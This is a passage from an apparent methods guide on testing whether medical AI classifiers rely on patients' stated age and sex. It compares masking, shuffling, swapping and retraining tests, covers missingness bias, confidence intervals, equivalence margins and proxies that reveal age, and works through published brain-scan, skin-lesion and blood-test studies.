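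The weights can come from the whole population or from patients who resemble this one. In the invented hospital, a dense shadow scores 79% for an older patient and 32% for a younger one. Half of all patients are older, so population weights give 56%. But 71% of patients with a dense shadow are older, because older people are ill more often. Weighting by that share gives 66%, which is the true risk for someone with a dense shadow whose age we don't know.

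A model trained without age would also give 66%. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) shows more generally that if a model's probabilities are as good as its inputs allow, averaging over an input with the second kind of weights produces the same predictions as the best possible model trained without that input. Real models fall short of this, so the two sets of predictions can differ.

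Population weights create the same impossible patients as shuffling. Weights based on similar patients avoid this, but for a chest X-ray they require a second network to estimate age and sex from the image. If that network is very accurate, almost all the weight goes to the patient's true age, so the model in effect still receives the age that was meant to be removed. The test will then show no drop even if the model relies heavily on the age entry.

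### Swapping the value

In a counterfactual swap, the tester changes only the stated age or sex and looks at each patient's score:

Change for one patient = *f*(*a*′, *x*) − *f*(*a*, *x*)

Swapping a patient's age or sex for another value doesn't require knowing who is ill, because the tester compares the model's outputs for the same patient before and after the swap. For sex, the tester usually enters the other category. For age, they can enter 30, 40, 50 and so on, and plot the model's output against age for each patient. The change from "younger" to "older" in the previous section was one such swap. Testers should report the average absolute change as well as the average change, since increases in some patients can cancel decreases in others.

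Swapping is a poor way to measure how much age and sex contribute to accuracy, because it gives the model information that is wrong for every patient. If we swap every age group in the invented hospital, the AUROC drops to 0.80, far below the 0.87 available without any age at all. Swaps can also create impossible patients, so Hooker and Mentch mark the part of each age curve that is realistic for that patient. Everything outside it deserves little trust. (Swapping sex in a written note is harder still, since words such as "she" have to change too.)

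### Training a new model without age and sex

Statisticians call the retrained test leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), where a covariate is an input. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues proposed it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) to measure an input's importance without assuming that the model is correct. The developer removes the input from the training data, repeats the whole training procedure, and measures how much the prediction error rises on patients that neither model has seen. The settings, training patients and test patients should all stay the same.

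A test can remove age and sex one at a time or together. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for such tests, calls removing them together leave-one-group-out. Removing both is safer when they carry overlapping information or interact, because a model that loses only one may recover part of it from the other. Training also involves chance, so two models can differ slightly even with identical inputs. Repeating each training run several times shows how large that variation is.

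Hooker and Mentch describe a variant called permute-and-relearn. The developer shuffles age in the training data and trains a new model on the result. The new model has as many inputs as the old one, which makes the statistical comparison fairer. It can also learn that the shuffled column is noise. The developer then evaluates the new model on realistic records.

A drop in performance means something different when the model is retrained without age. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, if both models are as good as possible, a change in performance shows that age is related to the diagnosis even after accounting for all the other inputs, which is a fact about the data. Fisher and colleagues call the measure "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models made by the same training procedure and doesn't measure how much either model relies on age.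 *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) does not hold the fitted model fixed.

The two kinds of test can therefore disagree without either being wrong. For example, if the bones in an X-ray also reveal the patient's age, blanking the age entry may make an existing model perform much worse, while a new model trained without the entry may do just as well by using the bones instead.

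Retraining a model on the same inputs might produce an equally accurate model that relies on age much more or much less. Fisher and colleagues propose calculating the lowest and highest reliance among all the models of a given type that perform nearly as well as a chosen reference. If the lowest value is large, all of these models rely heavily on age. If the highest is small, developers can drop age with little loss of accuracy. They worked out how to calculate this range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but how to do so for neural networks remained an open problem.

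### When the blank itself causes the failure

A model trained without blank inputs may fail when a field is blanked because the blank is unfamiliar to it, not because it needed the missing information. The clearest medical figures come from *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (Barua, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Its models classify skin lesions into six diagnoses using a smartphone photograph and 21 questionnaire fields, including age. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the share of cases classified correctly in each diagnosis, averaged across the diagnoses. Guessing would score about 0.17.

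Their large model scored 0.814 with complete fields and 0.452 with all of them blank. The same kind of image network, trained on photographs alone, scored 0.673. Training without the fields therefore lowered the score by about 14 points, while blanking them in the frozen model lowered it by 36. Missing information can't explain the other 22 points, because the network trained without it scored higher than the frozen model.

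The 22-point difference may have arisen because the model had not learned to handle blanks, or because it had come to depend on the fields for information it could have learned to read from the image. Only the second would be reliance. The figures are also rough, because the 0.814 comes from one training run and the test set contained only eight melanomas, which count for a sixth of the score. Blanking 21 fields is also a much harsher change than blanking two.

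Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018) made the best-known argument for retraining in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took a network that recognised everyday photographs with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the pictures was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it because it had never seen such pictures.

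They conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. In their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), they therefore make the same replacement in the training and test data and retrain the model from scratch, five times for each condition. They concede that the new model is not the one under study, and that its performance may not fall if another input contains the same information.

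Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, accept that blank inputs distort predictions but think retraining the model has a serious limit. They call the retrained model a surrogate and warn that what we learn from it may not hold for the original. I think they are right when the question is about a particular trained model. A hospital that wants to know whether the model it bought relies on the age entry can't find out by testing a different model.

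Song, Cha and Seo give another reason for caution in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026). On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 62% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but 5% when the same share was removed as one solid block. Neither pattern was chosen using a model, so the difference reflects how much information each pattern destroyed, not what any model had used.

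Jain and colleagues named the distortion **missingness bias**. When they blacked out parts of photographs, a standard image network began to label them "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. They instead used a transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of tokens, and left out the tokens for the hidden region. Retraining with half the image missing greatly changed how the standard network handled missing regions but hardly changed how the transformer did, so they could test the original transformer without retraining it.

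A tester may be able to do the same with a health-record model if age is a separate token, but not if the developers blended age into every other token. If the training records always included an age, removing it may also give the model an unusual input, and we can't tell how unusual from the experiments with photographs.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a repair that takes less computation and leaves the model frozen. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model gives each diagnosis with complete inputs and with parts hidden, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. If a brain-scan model classifies many more patients as healthy once irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, it has a large bias.

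One way to correct the bias is to run the model on complete and partly hidden versions of the same cases, then fit a formula, corrected output = *W* × output + *b*. The fit makes the corrected outputs on the partly hidden versions match the model's original outputs on the complete ones as closely as possible. A model with two possible diagnoses needs only six fitted numbers. In tests on medical images, exam questions and tables, this correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did. A model's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets.

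If the model gives each patient one score, this correction stretches and shifts all the scores in the same way, so their order and the AUROC stay the same (unless the fitted stretch is negative). It can therefore fix a sudden jump in false alarms after blanking but not a fall in AUROC. Because it pulls the answers towards those the model gave with age and sex, it can also hide part of a genuine effect. Testers who use it should report the results before and after correction.

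### Hiding inputs at random during training

Developers can avoid much of this trouble by training the model on records with missing fields from the start. For each training case, Barua and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 1 and keep each field with that probability, deciding separately for each one. They repeat the draw every time the case comes up, so a single model trains on records with all, some or none of their fields.

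One study hides a whole field at a time. In its data, an unanswered question with fixed categories is already coded as zeros in all its columns. The mask produces the same pattern, so the model can't distinguish a hidden answer from one the patient never gave. This doesn't work for age, which is rescaled so that 0 is the average, because a patient whose age is hidden then has the same age input as a patient of average age. A separate column for "age missing" would remove the ambiguity.

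They tested this on a smaller model. When it was trained on complete records, its score fell from 0.801 to 0.435 if all the fields were blank. When it was trained with fields randomly hidden, its score fell only from 0.784 to 0.706, though it scored 1.7 points lower than the first version on complete records. In heat maps of three example lesions, blanking the fields shifted the first version's focus to background hair and a surgical marker spot, while the second version's focus stayed on the lesion.

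Both versions were also trained to imitate the large model, which always received the complete record. This may have taught them to infer some of the hidden answers from the photograph. A version trained with random hiding but only on the true diagnoses fell from 0.733 to 0.675, so the hiding itself accounts for most of the protection.

Blanking the age entry is a fairer test of a frozen model if the model was trained with that entry randomly hidden. But this training also changes what the model relies on, because it learns to depend less on a field that is often missing. An auditor therefore can't retrain an ordinary model with random hiding and treat the result as a measurement of the original. The developers have to include random hiding in training before they release the model.

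### Choosing a method

No single method answers every question, and the easiest ones are the most likely to give the model inputs unlike any in its training data. Hameed and colleagues suggest an easy check, which is to train another model on randomly shuffled diagnoses and measure how well it does when it has learned nothing. If the model under test scores lower than that model after masking, the cause is more likely to be unfamiliar inputs than lost information.

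| Method | Question answered | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" code or blank | Does this model do worse without the stated values? | One extra scoring run | The model may fail because the blank is unfamiliar, or treat it as a sign of illness |
| Mean or most common value | Does this model do worse if everyone has the same age and sex? | One run per value tried | Error rates depend on the value chosen |
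| Shuffling between all patients | How much worse does this model do with other people's values? | Several runs | Impossible patients can exaggerate reliance |
| Shuffling between similar patients | How much does this model use what the other inputs don't reveal? | Several runs and an estimate of which values fit each record | Finds little if the other inputs reveal age and sex |
| Averaging over plausible values | How well does this model do if it must allow for every plausible age and sex? | One score per patient for each value; sometimes a second model | Impossible patients with population weights; hidden reliance with weights from similar patients |
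| Swapping the value | How far does this patient's score move? | One run per value; no diagnoses needed | A fall in AUROC overstates what age and sex contribute |
| Training a new model without them | What do age and sex add beyond the other inputs? | At least one full training run, preferably several | The new model may differ from the original and use proxies instead |
| Random hiding during training | How much does a model that is used to gaps lose? | Changes to training before release, and perhaps slightly lower accuracy | The result doesn't apply to a model trained on complete records |

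## Masking tests worked through, and how to tell a real change from noise

In *Anchoring the Eigengap*, a paper about learning from small datasets, Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen-model test on a model that sorts brain scans into stroke, Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls. When they hid the stated age and sex, the overall AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.910, and they concluded that the model relies mainly on the scan. The test, reported in a short appendix, is a good worked example because the team published the figures for every class, and those figures don't support the conclusion very well.

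### Masking age and sex in brain-scan captions

The team trained the model on MRI scans paired with captions such as "75-year-old male diagnosed with stroke". One network turns the scan into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same with the caption. Training makes the two lists more alike when the scan and caption belong together, and less alike when they don't. Once trained, such a model usually diagnoses a scan by comparing it with one caption for each possible diagnosis and choosing the closest match.

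The test set had 1,519 scans. The 300 stroke scans came from ENIGMA, an international research collection, and the other 1,219 came from ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease. For each class, the team calculated how well the model ranked its members above everyone else, and then averaged the three AUROCs. These are the results with the words hidden for every patient:

| Hidden | Overall | Alzheimer's vs rest | Stroke vs rest | Controls vs rest |
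|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.927 | 0.926 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Age and sex | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.978 | 0.830 |
| Age | 0.914 | 0.918 | 0.978 | 0.843 |
| Sex | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.972 | 0.896 |

The team also hid only 20% of the entries, to imitate incomplete hospital records:

| Hidden for 20% | Overall | Alzheimer's vs rest | Stroke vs rest | Controls vs rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.927 | 0.926 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
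| Age and sex | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.862 |
| Age | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.975 | 0.862 |
| Sex | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.973 | 0.879 |

Masking age and sex for everyone hardly changed the stroke and Alzheimer's figures, but the control figure fell by 0.049. The model now put about 17 of every 100 pairs of a control and a patient in the wrong order, up from 12.

Hiding sex alone raised three of the four figures. A rise is also evidence of reliance, since the scores must have changed. The model may use the words "male" and "female" in a way that makes its diagnoses worse, or the rise may be chance. The effects also aren't additive. In the control class, hiding age lowers the figure by 0.036 and hiding sex raises it by 0.017, yet hiding both lowers it by 0.049. So including sex appears to make the diagnoses worse when age is also included, and better when age is hidden. Noise would explain this as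 well as any reason we could invent.

In the 20% table, the control class dropped by 0.017, about a third of its drop under full masking. That is roughly what we should expect from counting pairs, because if a fifth of patients have masked captions, 36% of all pairs contain at least one of them. For Alzheimer's, however, the drop was nearly as large as under full masking. This side effect of partial masking probably occurs because masking shifts the scores up or down, so masked and unmasked patients are no longer on the same scale.

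### Does the model rely mainly on the scan?

The three-class average understates the effect, because performance on healthy controls got a good deal worse while the other two classes hardly changed. We would expect age to matter for healthy controls, since how much brain shrinkage is normal depends on age. If that explains the drop, the model was using age in a medically sound way. But a model that confuses healthy old brains with Alzheimer's should also do worse on the Alzheimer's figure, which fell by only 0.005.

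Part of the drop may be missingness bias, in which a model performs worse because its input has a gap unlike anything in its training data. The paper doesn't specify whether the team deleted the words or replaced them with a blank, or whether the training captions ever left them out.

Other features of the experiment could make the drop too small. During training, the model compares 16 scans with 16 captions at a time. With only three diagnoses, at least six captions must name the same one, and little except age and sex distinguishes them. Training therefore rewards the scan network for estimating age and sex from the image, and hiding the age and sex words afterwards doesn't undo this. Those words may also have little influence at test time if the model compares each scan with three captions that all state the same age and sex, because they then can't do much to favour one diagnosis over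 another.

The stroke result is hard to interpret because the stroke scans came from a different collection. The ENIGMA patients were 17 to 93 years old, while nobody in ADNI was under 55, so any stated age below 55 in the training captions meant stroke. The model did just as well without this clue, so it could recognise these patients in some other way. It may have detected the stroke damage. It may also have detected differences between the two collections' scanners, much as the pneumonia network in the first section recognised Mount Sinai's X-rays. The team stripped the skull from each image and corrected its brightness, which reduces such differences but may not remove them.

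The paper's main results contain a better argument for the scan. Dhinagar and colleagues also trained the same type of scan network on the diagnoses alone, without captions, and it averaged 0.947, higher than the caption model's 0.917. So the scans in this dataset are enough for a good score without any stated age or sex. This isn't a retrained test, though, because the training method changed too. A fair comparison would need a caption model trained on captions without age or sex, such as "diagnosed with stroke", which the team did not train. They also did not check how well age and sex alone would predict the three classes.

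The tables support the narrower claim that this model ranks most patients about as well without their age and sex as inputs. They don't show whether it relies on signs of age in the scan. They also lack confidence intervals, so even the drop in the control class needs to be tested against chance.

### How far chance can move an AUROC

On a different set of 1,519 scans, every figure in these tables would have come out slightly different. The standard error (SE) measures how much an estimate typically varies for this reason. For an AUROC of *A*, with *m* patients in the class of interest and *n* others, a common approximation is:

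SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] ÷ (*m* × *n*)

*Q*₁ = *A* ÷ (2 − *A*) approximates the chance that two ill patients both score higher than the same healthy one. *Q*₂ = 2*A*² ÷ (1 + *A*) approximates the chance that one ill patient scores higher than two healthy ones. For stroke, *A* is 0.976, *m* is 300 and *n* is 1,219, so *Q*₁ is 0.9531 and *Q*₂ is 0.9641. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.02, 0.16 and 14.09. Their sum divided by 365,700 is 0.000039, and the square root of that is about 0.006.

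A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.964 to 0.988. The stroke figure changed by 0.002 when the team masked age and sex.

The formula treats every scan as a separate patient, but ADNI scanned people repeatedly. Its 4,098 scans come from 1,188 people, or about 3.4 scans each. Two scans of the same person share much of their information, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. If repeat scans added nothing, the 1,219 test scans would carry only as much information as about 350 scans of different people. The standard error for the stroke figure would change modestly, because each stroke patient had one scan and most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of stroke patients. For the Alzheimer's and control figures, the standard error could nearly double.

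Comparing two AUROCs from the same patients is easier than comparing two from different patients. If the test set happens to contain many easy cases, both figures rise together and the difference between them changes little. The standard error of the difference is:

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂

Here *r* is the correlation between the two estimates. For stroke, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009 if *r* is 0, 0.006 if *r* is 0.5, and 0.003 if *r* is 0.9. The change of 0.002 is smaller than all three.

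The drop in the control class is probably real. The paper doesn't give the number of controls in the test set, but if there were about 700, the standard errors would be about 0.009 before masking and 0.011 after. If *r* is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.010. In the worst case for repeat scans, it rises to 0.019, and the drop of 0.049 is still more than twice that.

Readers have to guess at *r* because it depends on each patient's two scores. The team that ran the test has those scores and can calculate the interval directly with a **paired bootstrap**:

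1. From the list of test patients, draw patients at random until there are as many draws as patients. Each patient goes back into the list after every draw, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include every scan of each drawn patient.
3. Calculate the AUROC with and without masking on this same sample, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

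Drawing patients rather than scans accounts for repeat scans of the same patient, and using the same sample for both AUROCs accounts for the correlation between them. When the ill and the healthy come from separate collections, as here, it makes sense to draw from each separately so that the number of people in each group stays fixed.

The **DeLong test** gives a similar answer without resampling. It starts by calculating the share of healthy patients that each ill patient outscores. In the five-patient table in the first section, patient A outscores all three healthy patients and B outscores two, so their shares are 1 and 0.67. The AUROC is the average of these shares, 0.83. Each healthy patient also gets a share, which is the proportion of ill patients who outscore them.

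To test the effect of masking, the tester calculates every patient's share twice, with and without the input, and takes the difference. The standard error of the change in AUROC then follows from how much these differences vary:

SE² = (variance among the ill ÷ number of ill) + (variance among the healthy ÷ number of healthy)

A change more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero is significant at the usual 5% level. The ordinary DeLong test assumes one case per patient. If patients have repeat scans, the tester needs a version designed for grouped data, or the bootstrap.

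Testing many combinations also produces some large changes by chance. The two brain-scan tables contain 24 comparisons with the original figures. If masking had no effect, we would still expect about one of them to be significant.

### Training runs add more noise

In a frozen-model test, random variation comes mainly from the choice of patients. A retrained test adds random variation between training runs, which can be large. Dhinagar and colleagues' caption model averaged 0.952 for stroke over repeated training runs, while the model they masked scored 0.976. That gap is about ten times as large as the change from masking.

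Suppose a developer trains one caption model with age and sex and one without. The overall AUROC of Dhinagar and colleagues' model varied by about 0.010 between runs. If both of the developer's models vary by that much, the difference between them will vary by about 0.014 (√2 × 0.010) even when age and sex contribute nothing. Averaging eight runs of each version reduces this to 0.005. *Joint-Individual Fusion Structure with Fusion Attention Module for Multi-Modal Skin Cancer Classification* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also reports averages over repeated runs, giving the mean and spread of five runs of every model on one of its datasets.

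A study of blood tests shows how much the result of a masking test can also depend on where it is run. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) built a model for patients with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It uses a series of routine blood results to predict which of 162 diagnoses each patient will receive in the next two years. The model also receives the patient's age with each set of results, and the patient's sex as a separate token.

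The team retrained the model with age, sex or both set to zero. They tested each version on patients from their own hospital in Munich and on two American datasets, MIMIC-IV (from a Boston hospital) and CoMMpass (a myeloma study).

| Test patients | AUROC of full model | Change without sex | Change without age | Change without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 0.740 | −0.004 | +0.004 | +0.002 |
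| MIMIC-IV | 0.642 | −0.014 | −0.013 | −0.023 |
| CoMMpass | 0.616 | −0.029 | −0.024 | −0.019 |

A team that tested only in Munich would conclude that age and sex add nothing. Lübberstedt and colleagues suggest that the Munich model can recover age from other inputs, because it receives creatinine and two estimates of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine and age. CoMMpass lacks both estimates and supplies only 11 of the 39 blood tests the model expects. But MIMIC-IV includes the estimates, and the model still lost 0.023 there, so this explanation is at best partial.

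Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. In CoMMpass, removing both inputs reduced performance less than removing sex alone, although taking away more information shouldn't help a well-trained model. The published intervals are also likely to be too narrow. The Munich test set has 1,579 series of blood results from 390 patients, and the bootstrap resampled series rather than patients. With about four series per patient, the true intervals could be up to twice as wide.

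Masking age in the finished model gave a different result from retraining. It harmed predictions of cardiovascular disease and death more than masking any other input did. For type 2 diabetes, masking age and glucose together lowered the AUROC by 0.066, which is 0.017 more than the sum of the two separate drops. This was the most striking result among 780 pairs of inputs, each tested on eight groups of diagnoses, so chance may have inflated it. The team interprets the results to mean that the finished model uses age but could have learned to do without it. That is plausible, but the two tests don't measure quite the same thing. The retrained figures are averages over individual diagnoses, which could hide a real loss for heart disease.

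### When the absence of a drop is evidence

A non-significant drop in performance doesn't show that a model can do without age and sex. A small test set gives wide confidence intervals, so almost any drop will be non-significant. A team that hoped to find no reliance could get that result by testing too few patients.

To show that a loss is negligible, testers need an **equivalence margin**, which is the largest change they are willing to treat as unimportant. They have to set it before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to choose one that the results happen to satisfy. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here are four invented results with a margin of 0.01 in either direction:

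| Drop in AUROC | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −0.004 to 0.008 | Any change is smaller than the margin |
| 0.002 | −0.020 to 0.024 | The test was too small to settle the question |
| 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.009 | There is a real loss, but it is smaller than the margin |
| 0.049 | 0.012 to 0.086 | There is a real loss, and it is larger than the margin |

The first two rows have the same drop, and neither is significant, yet only the first is evidence of equivalence. (Statisticians often use a 90% interval for this purpose, which corresponds to a 5% test at each end of the margin. A 95% interval is stricter.)

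The stroke result in the brain-scan study falls between those two rows. If *r* is 0.9, the interval for the change runs from a loss of about 0.003 to a gain of about 0.008, which is within the margin. If *r* is 0.5, the interval extends outside it, from a loss of 0.010 to a gain of 0.014. Dhinagar and colleagues could settle this quickly from the scores they already have.

No standard margin exists, and the right one depends on the consequences of errors. A hospital could decide how many extra missed strokes per thousand patients it would tolerate and use that number as the margin. That is easier to defend than a margin on the AUROC, which has no direct meaning for patients.

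### The same drop reported as a benefit

Researchers who build skin-cancer models often run the same comparison, but in the hope that the extra inputs will improve the model. They train it on photographs alone, then add the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location on the body (sometimes with other facts), and present the improvement as a success. Azeem, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Superpixel Graph Transformer with Metadata for Skin Lesion Classification*, reported accuracy gains of three to five percentage points on four public datasets. Atiq and Fattah (2025), in *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification*, found smaller gains with another design, and *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images* reported a gain of nearly five points.

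| Source | Dataset | Accuracy without patient data | Accuracy with patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azeem and colleagues | ISIC 2024 | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Azeem and colleagues | HAM10000 | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Azeem and colleagues | PAD-UFES-20 | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Azeem and colleagues | HIBA | 90.1% | 95.4% |
| Atiq and Fattah | HAM10000 | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Atiq and Fattah | ISIC 2019 | 87.1% | 88.6% |

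The table shows masking results when read from right to left. Dhinagar and colleagues saw a small drop in accuracy as a good sign because it suggested that their model relied on the scan, while the skin-cancer teams welcomed a larger drop because it suggested that patient data help. Both interpretations can be right, since age is a real risk factor for skin cancer. But we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the link between age and diagnosis in these photograph collections also holds in an ordinary clinic.

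The gains are also hard to attribute to age and sex. In *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images*, adding age to the photographs raised accuracy by 0.8 points and adding sex raised it by 1.8, while adding the lesion's location raised it by 3.3. In *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*, the "demographics" inputs include the name of the hospital. Adding them significantly improved one version of the model, but some or all of the gain could come from differences in cancer rates between hospitals.

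Azeem and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They tested on a fifth of each dataset, or about 460 of the 2,298 cases in PAD-UFES-20, so the five-point gain there amounts to about 23 more correct diagnoses.

Removing age, sex and location lowers the performance of Atiq and Fattah's model by 2.2 points on HAM10000. They also present heat maps as confirmation that the model bases its predictions on the lesion. But a heat map of this kind marks only the parts of the photograph that influenced the prediction, so it can't show how much the model relies on the age field.

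Gains can also shrink or grow on new data, so a result from one test set is a poor guide to the next. *Multimodal deep learning ensemble framework for skin cancer detection* reports that an earlier model by Nils Gessert improved slightly when given age, sex and location, but that the benefit was smaller on the official test set of the competition the model was built for. Lübberstedt and colleagues found the reverse, that age and sex mattered more on external data.

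### What AUROC hides

When AUROC is already close to 1, it can change very little even if the model improves substantially. In *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images*, adding all the patient data raised AUROC only from 0.990 to 0.997, but accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.0% and the share of wrongly ordered pairs (1 − AUROC) fell by almost two thirds. It therefore helps to report 1 − AUROC as well, especially when the starting AUROC is above 0.95.

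A small change in AUROC can also mean a large change in workload. The total-body photography model picks out suspicious lesions for a doctor to examine. When its developers withheld information about how each lesion compared with the patient's others, the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.956. At a threshold that catches 80% of cancers, the model then flagged about 73 lesions for each cancer it found, up from about 51. The withheld input was neither age nor sex, but masking those could have the same effect. Testers should set the clinic's threshold on unmasked data, then count missed cases and false alarms at that threshold before and after masking.

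When the disease is rare, testers should also check how many of the highest-scoring patients have the disease. Average precision summarises this, which is why Lübberstedt and colleagues report it alongside AUROC.

A model is well **calibrated** if its predicted probabilities match what happens. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should turn out to be ill. Testers can check this by sorting patients into ten equal groups by score and comparing each group's average predicted risk with the share who have the disease. Lübberstedt and colleagues did so for their full model and two simpler ones. All three were well calibrated after the team fitted a curve to convert scores into probabilities, even though their AUROCs differed by as much as 0.11 for one group of diagnoses. They don't report calibration for the versions without age and sex. In a frozen-model test, the tester should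 fit such a curve once, on the unmasked scores, because refitting it after masking would correct the shift that the test should detect.

An overall AUROC can also be much higher than the AUROC within groups of patients. In the Munich data, the model scored 0.82 overall for predicting the spread of cancer to the lungs or digestive organs, but only about 0.60 within each type of cancer. The overall figure is higher because about 28% of the ovarian cancer cases had this outcome, compared with 1% of the myeloma cases. A rule based only on cancer type would score about 0.78.

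Sex is part of this, since every ovarian cancer patient in the data is female. Averaged over all diagnoses, the AUROC was 0.721 among women and 0.678 among men, both lower than the 0.740 for everyone together. Lübberstedt and colleagues take this to mean that the model's performance depends partly on differences between the sexes. Yet removing the sex entry and retraining lowered the AUROC by only 0.004 in Munich, so a tester who reported only that figure would have missed the dependence.

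Finally, scores can change a great deal for individual patients without affecting the average. *PRISM*, a study of skin-cancer diagnosis, follows single patients as the model receives one fact at a time. From the photograph alone, the model gave one melanoma a 64% probability of being a harmless mole. Adding the patient's age, 82, made melanoma the leading diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly ranked a harmless mole first, but adding the patient's history of cancer wrongly switched the diagnosis to melanoma.

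*PRISM* selected these cases as illustrations, so we don't know how common such switches are. Any masking test can measure their frequency, because the tester already has two scores for every patient. If masking moves 50 patients in a thousand above the threshold and 50 others below it, the error rates may stay the same, even though the stated age and sex decided the result for 100 people.

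## Why a model can pass the test and still rely on age or sex

A masking test leaves any proxies for age and sex in place, so a model can pass it and still rely on age almost as heavily as a model that fails. The same problem affects models that never receive age or sex. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, use the term "fairness under unawareness" for the standard that counts a model as fair if it doesn't explicitly use such attributes. A model without an age field meets that standard automatically, even if its score closely follows the patient's age.

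### A worked example with two models

We can measure the problem in an invented example, where we know what each model uses. A scan shows one sign of disease, recorded as a number we'll call the signal. The signal averages 1 in ill patients and 0 in healthy ones, and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Ill patients are also 8 years older on average, and age has a standard deviation of 8 years within each group. If we count age in units of 8 years from the average age of healthy patients, it has the same distribution as the signal. Within each group, the signal and age are unrelated.

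When the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, a short formula gives the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(difference between the two averages ÷ √(sum of the two variances))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, and the variance is the standard deviation squared. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by *d*, this becomes Φ(*d*/√2). (Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, use the same formula to measure how easily an outsider could tell whether a patient's X-ray was in a model's training data.)

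The scan also reveals age, though imprecisely. Suppose the age that a model can infer from it equals the true age plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.47 units. That is 3.8 years, or a mean error of about 3 years. The best possible scores are then:

1. With the signal alone, the averages differ by 1, so the AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.760.
2. With the signal plus the true age, the averages differ by 2 and each group's variance is 2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√4) = 0.841.
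3. With the signal plus the inferred age, the error raises the variance of age from 1 to 1.22, so the best model gives the inferred age a weight of 1/1.22, or 0.82. The averages then differ by 1.82 and each group's variance is also 1.82, so the AUROC is Φ(1.82/√3.64) = 0.830.

One model receives an age token and adds that age to the signal. It ignores the age in the scan, which adds no information once the model has the exact age. A second model adds 0.82 × the age it infers from the scan to the signal and ignores the token, if it has one.

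When a tester gives every patient the average age, the first model can rank patients only by the signal, and its AUROC falls from 0.841 to 0.760. Shuffling the ages lowers it further, to 0.681 if half the patients are ill. In half of the pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, both receive ages from the same group, and the ill patient scores higher with probability Φ(1/2) = 0.691. In a quarter of the pairs, the ill patient receives an ill person's age and the healthy patient a healthy person's, and the probability is Φ(1) = 0.841. In the remaining quarter, those ages are swapped, and the probability is Φ(0) = 0.5. The AUROC is the weighted average of these three probabilities.

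If the developer instead trains a new model without the token, the new model learns to use the age in the scan and reaches 0.830.

The second model scores 0.830 whatever the tester does to the token. We can expose its reliance on age by comparing only patients of the same age. True age then can't help the model, and the error in the inferred age only adds noise. The averages differ by 1 and each group's variance is 1 + 0.82² × 0.47² = 1.15, so the AUROC is Φ(1/√2.30) = 0.745. A model that used only the signal would score 0.760 both overall and among patients of the same age.

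| Model | Test | AUROC | Likely conclusion | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the age token | Everyone gets the average age | 0.841 → 0.760 | The model relies on the stated age | Yes |
| Uses the age token | Shuffled ages | 0.841 → 0.681 | Age adds 0.160 to the AUROC | No, it adds 0.081 |
| Uses the age token | New model trained without the token | 0.841 → 0.830 | Age hardly matters | No, the new model infers it from the scan |
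| Infers age from the scan | Any change to the token | 0.830 → 0.830 | The model doesn't rely on age | No |
| Infers age from the scan | Only patients of the same age | 0.830 → 0.745 | Part of the performance came from age | Yes |

The second model's hidden reliance on age is nearly as strong as the first model's open reliance. If two patients have the same signal but one is ten years older, the first model gives the older patient 3.5 times the younger patient's odds of disease, and the second gives about 2.8 times.

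### How well must the scan reveal age?

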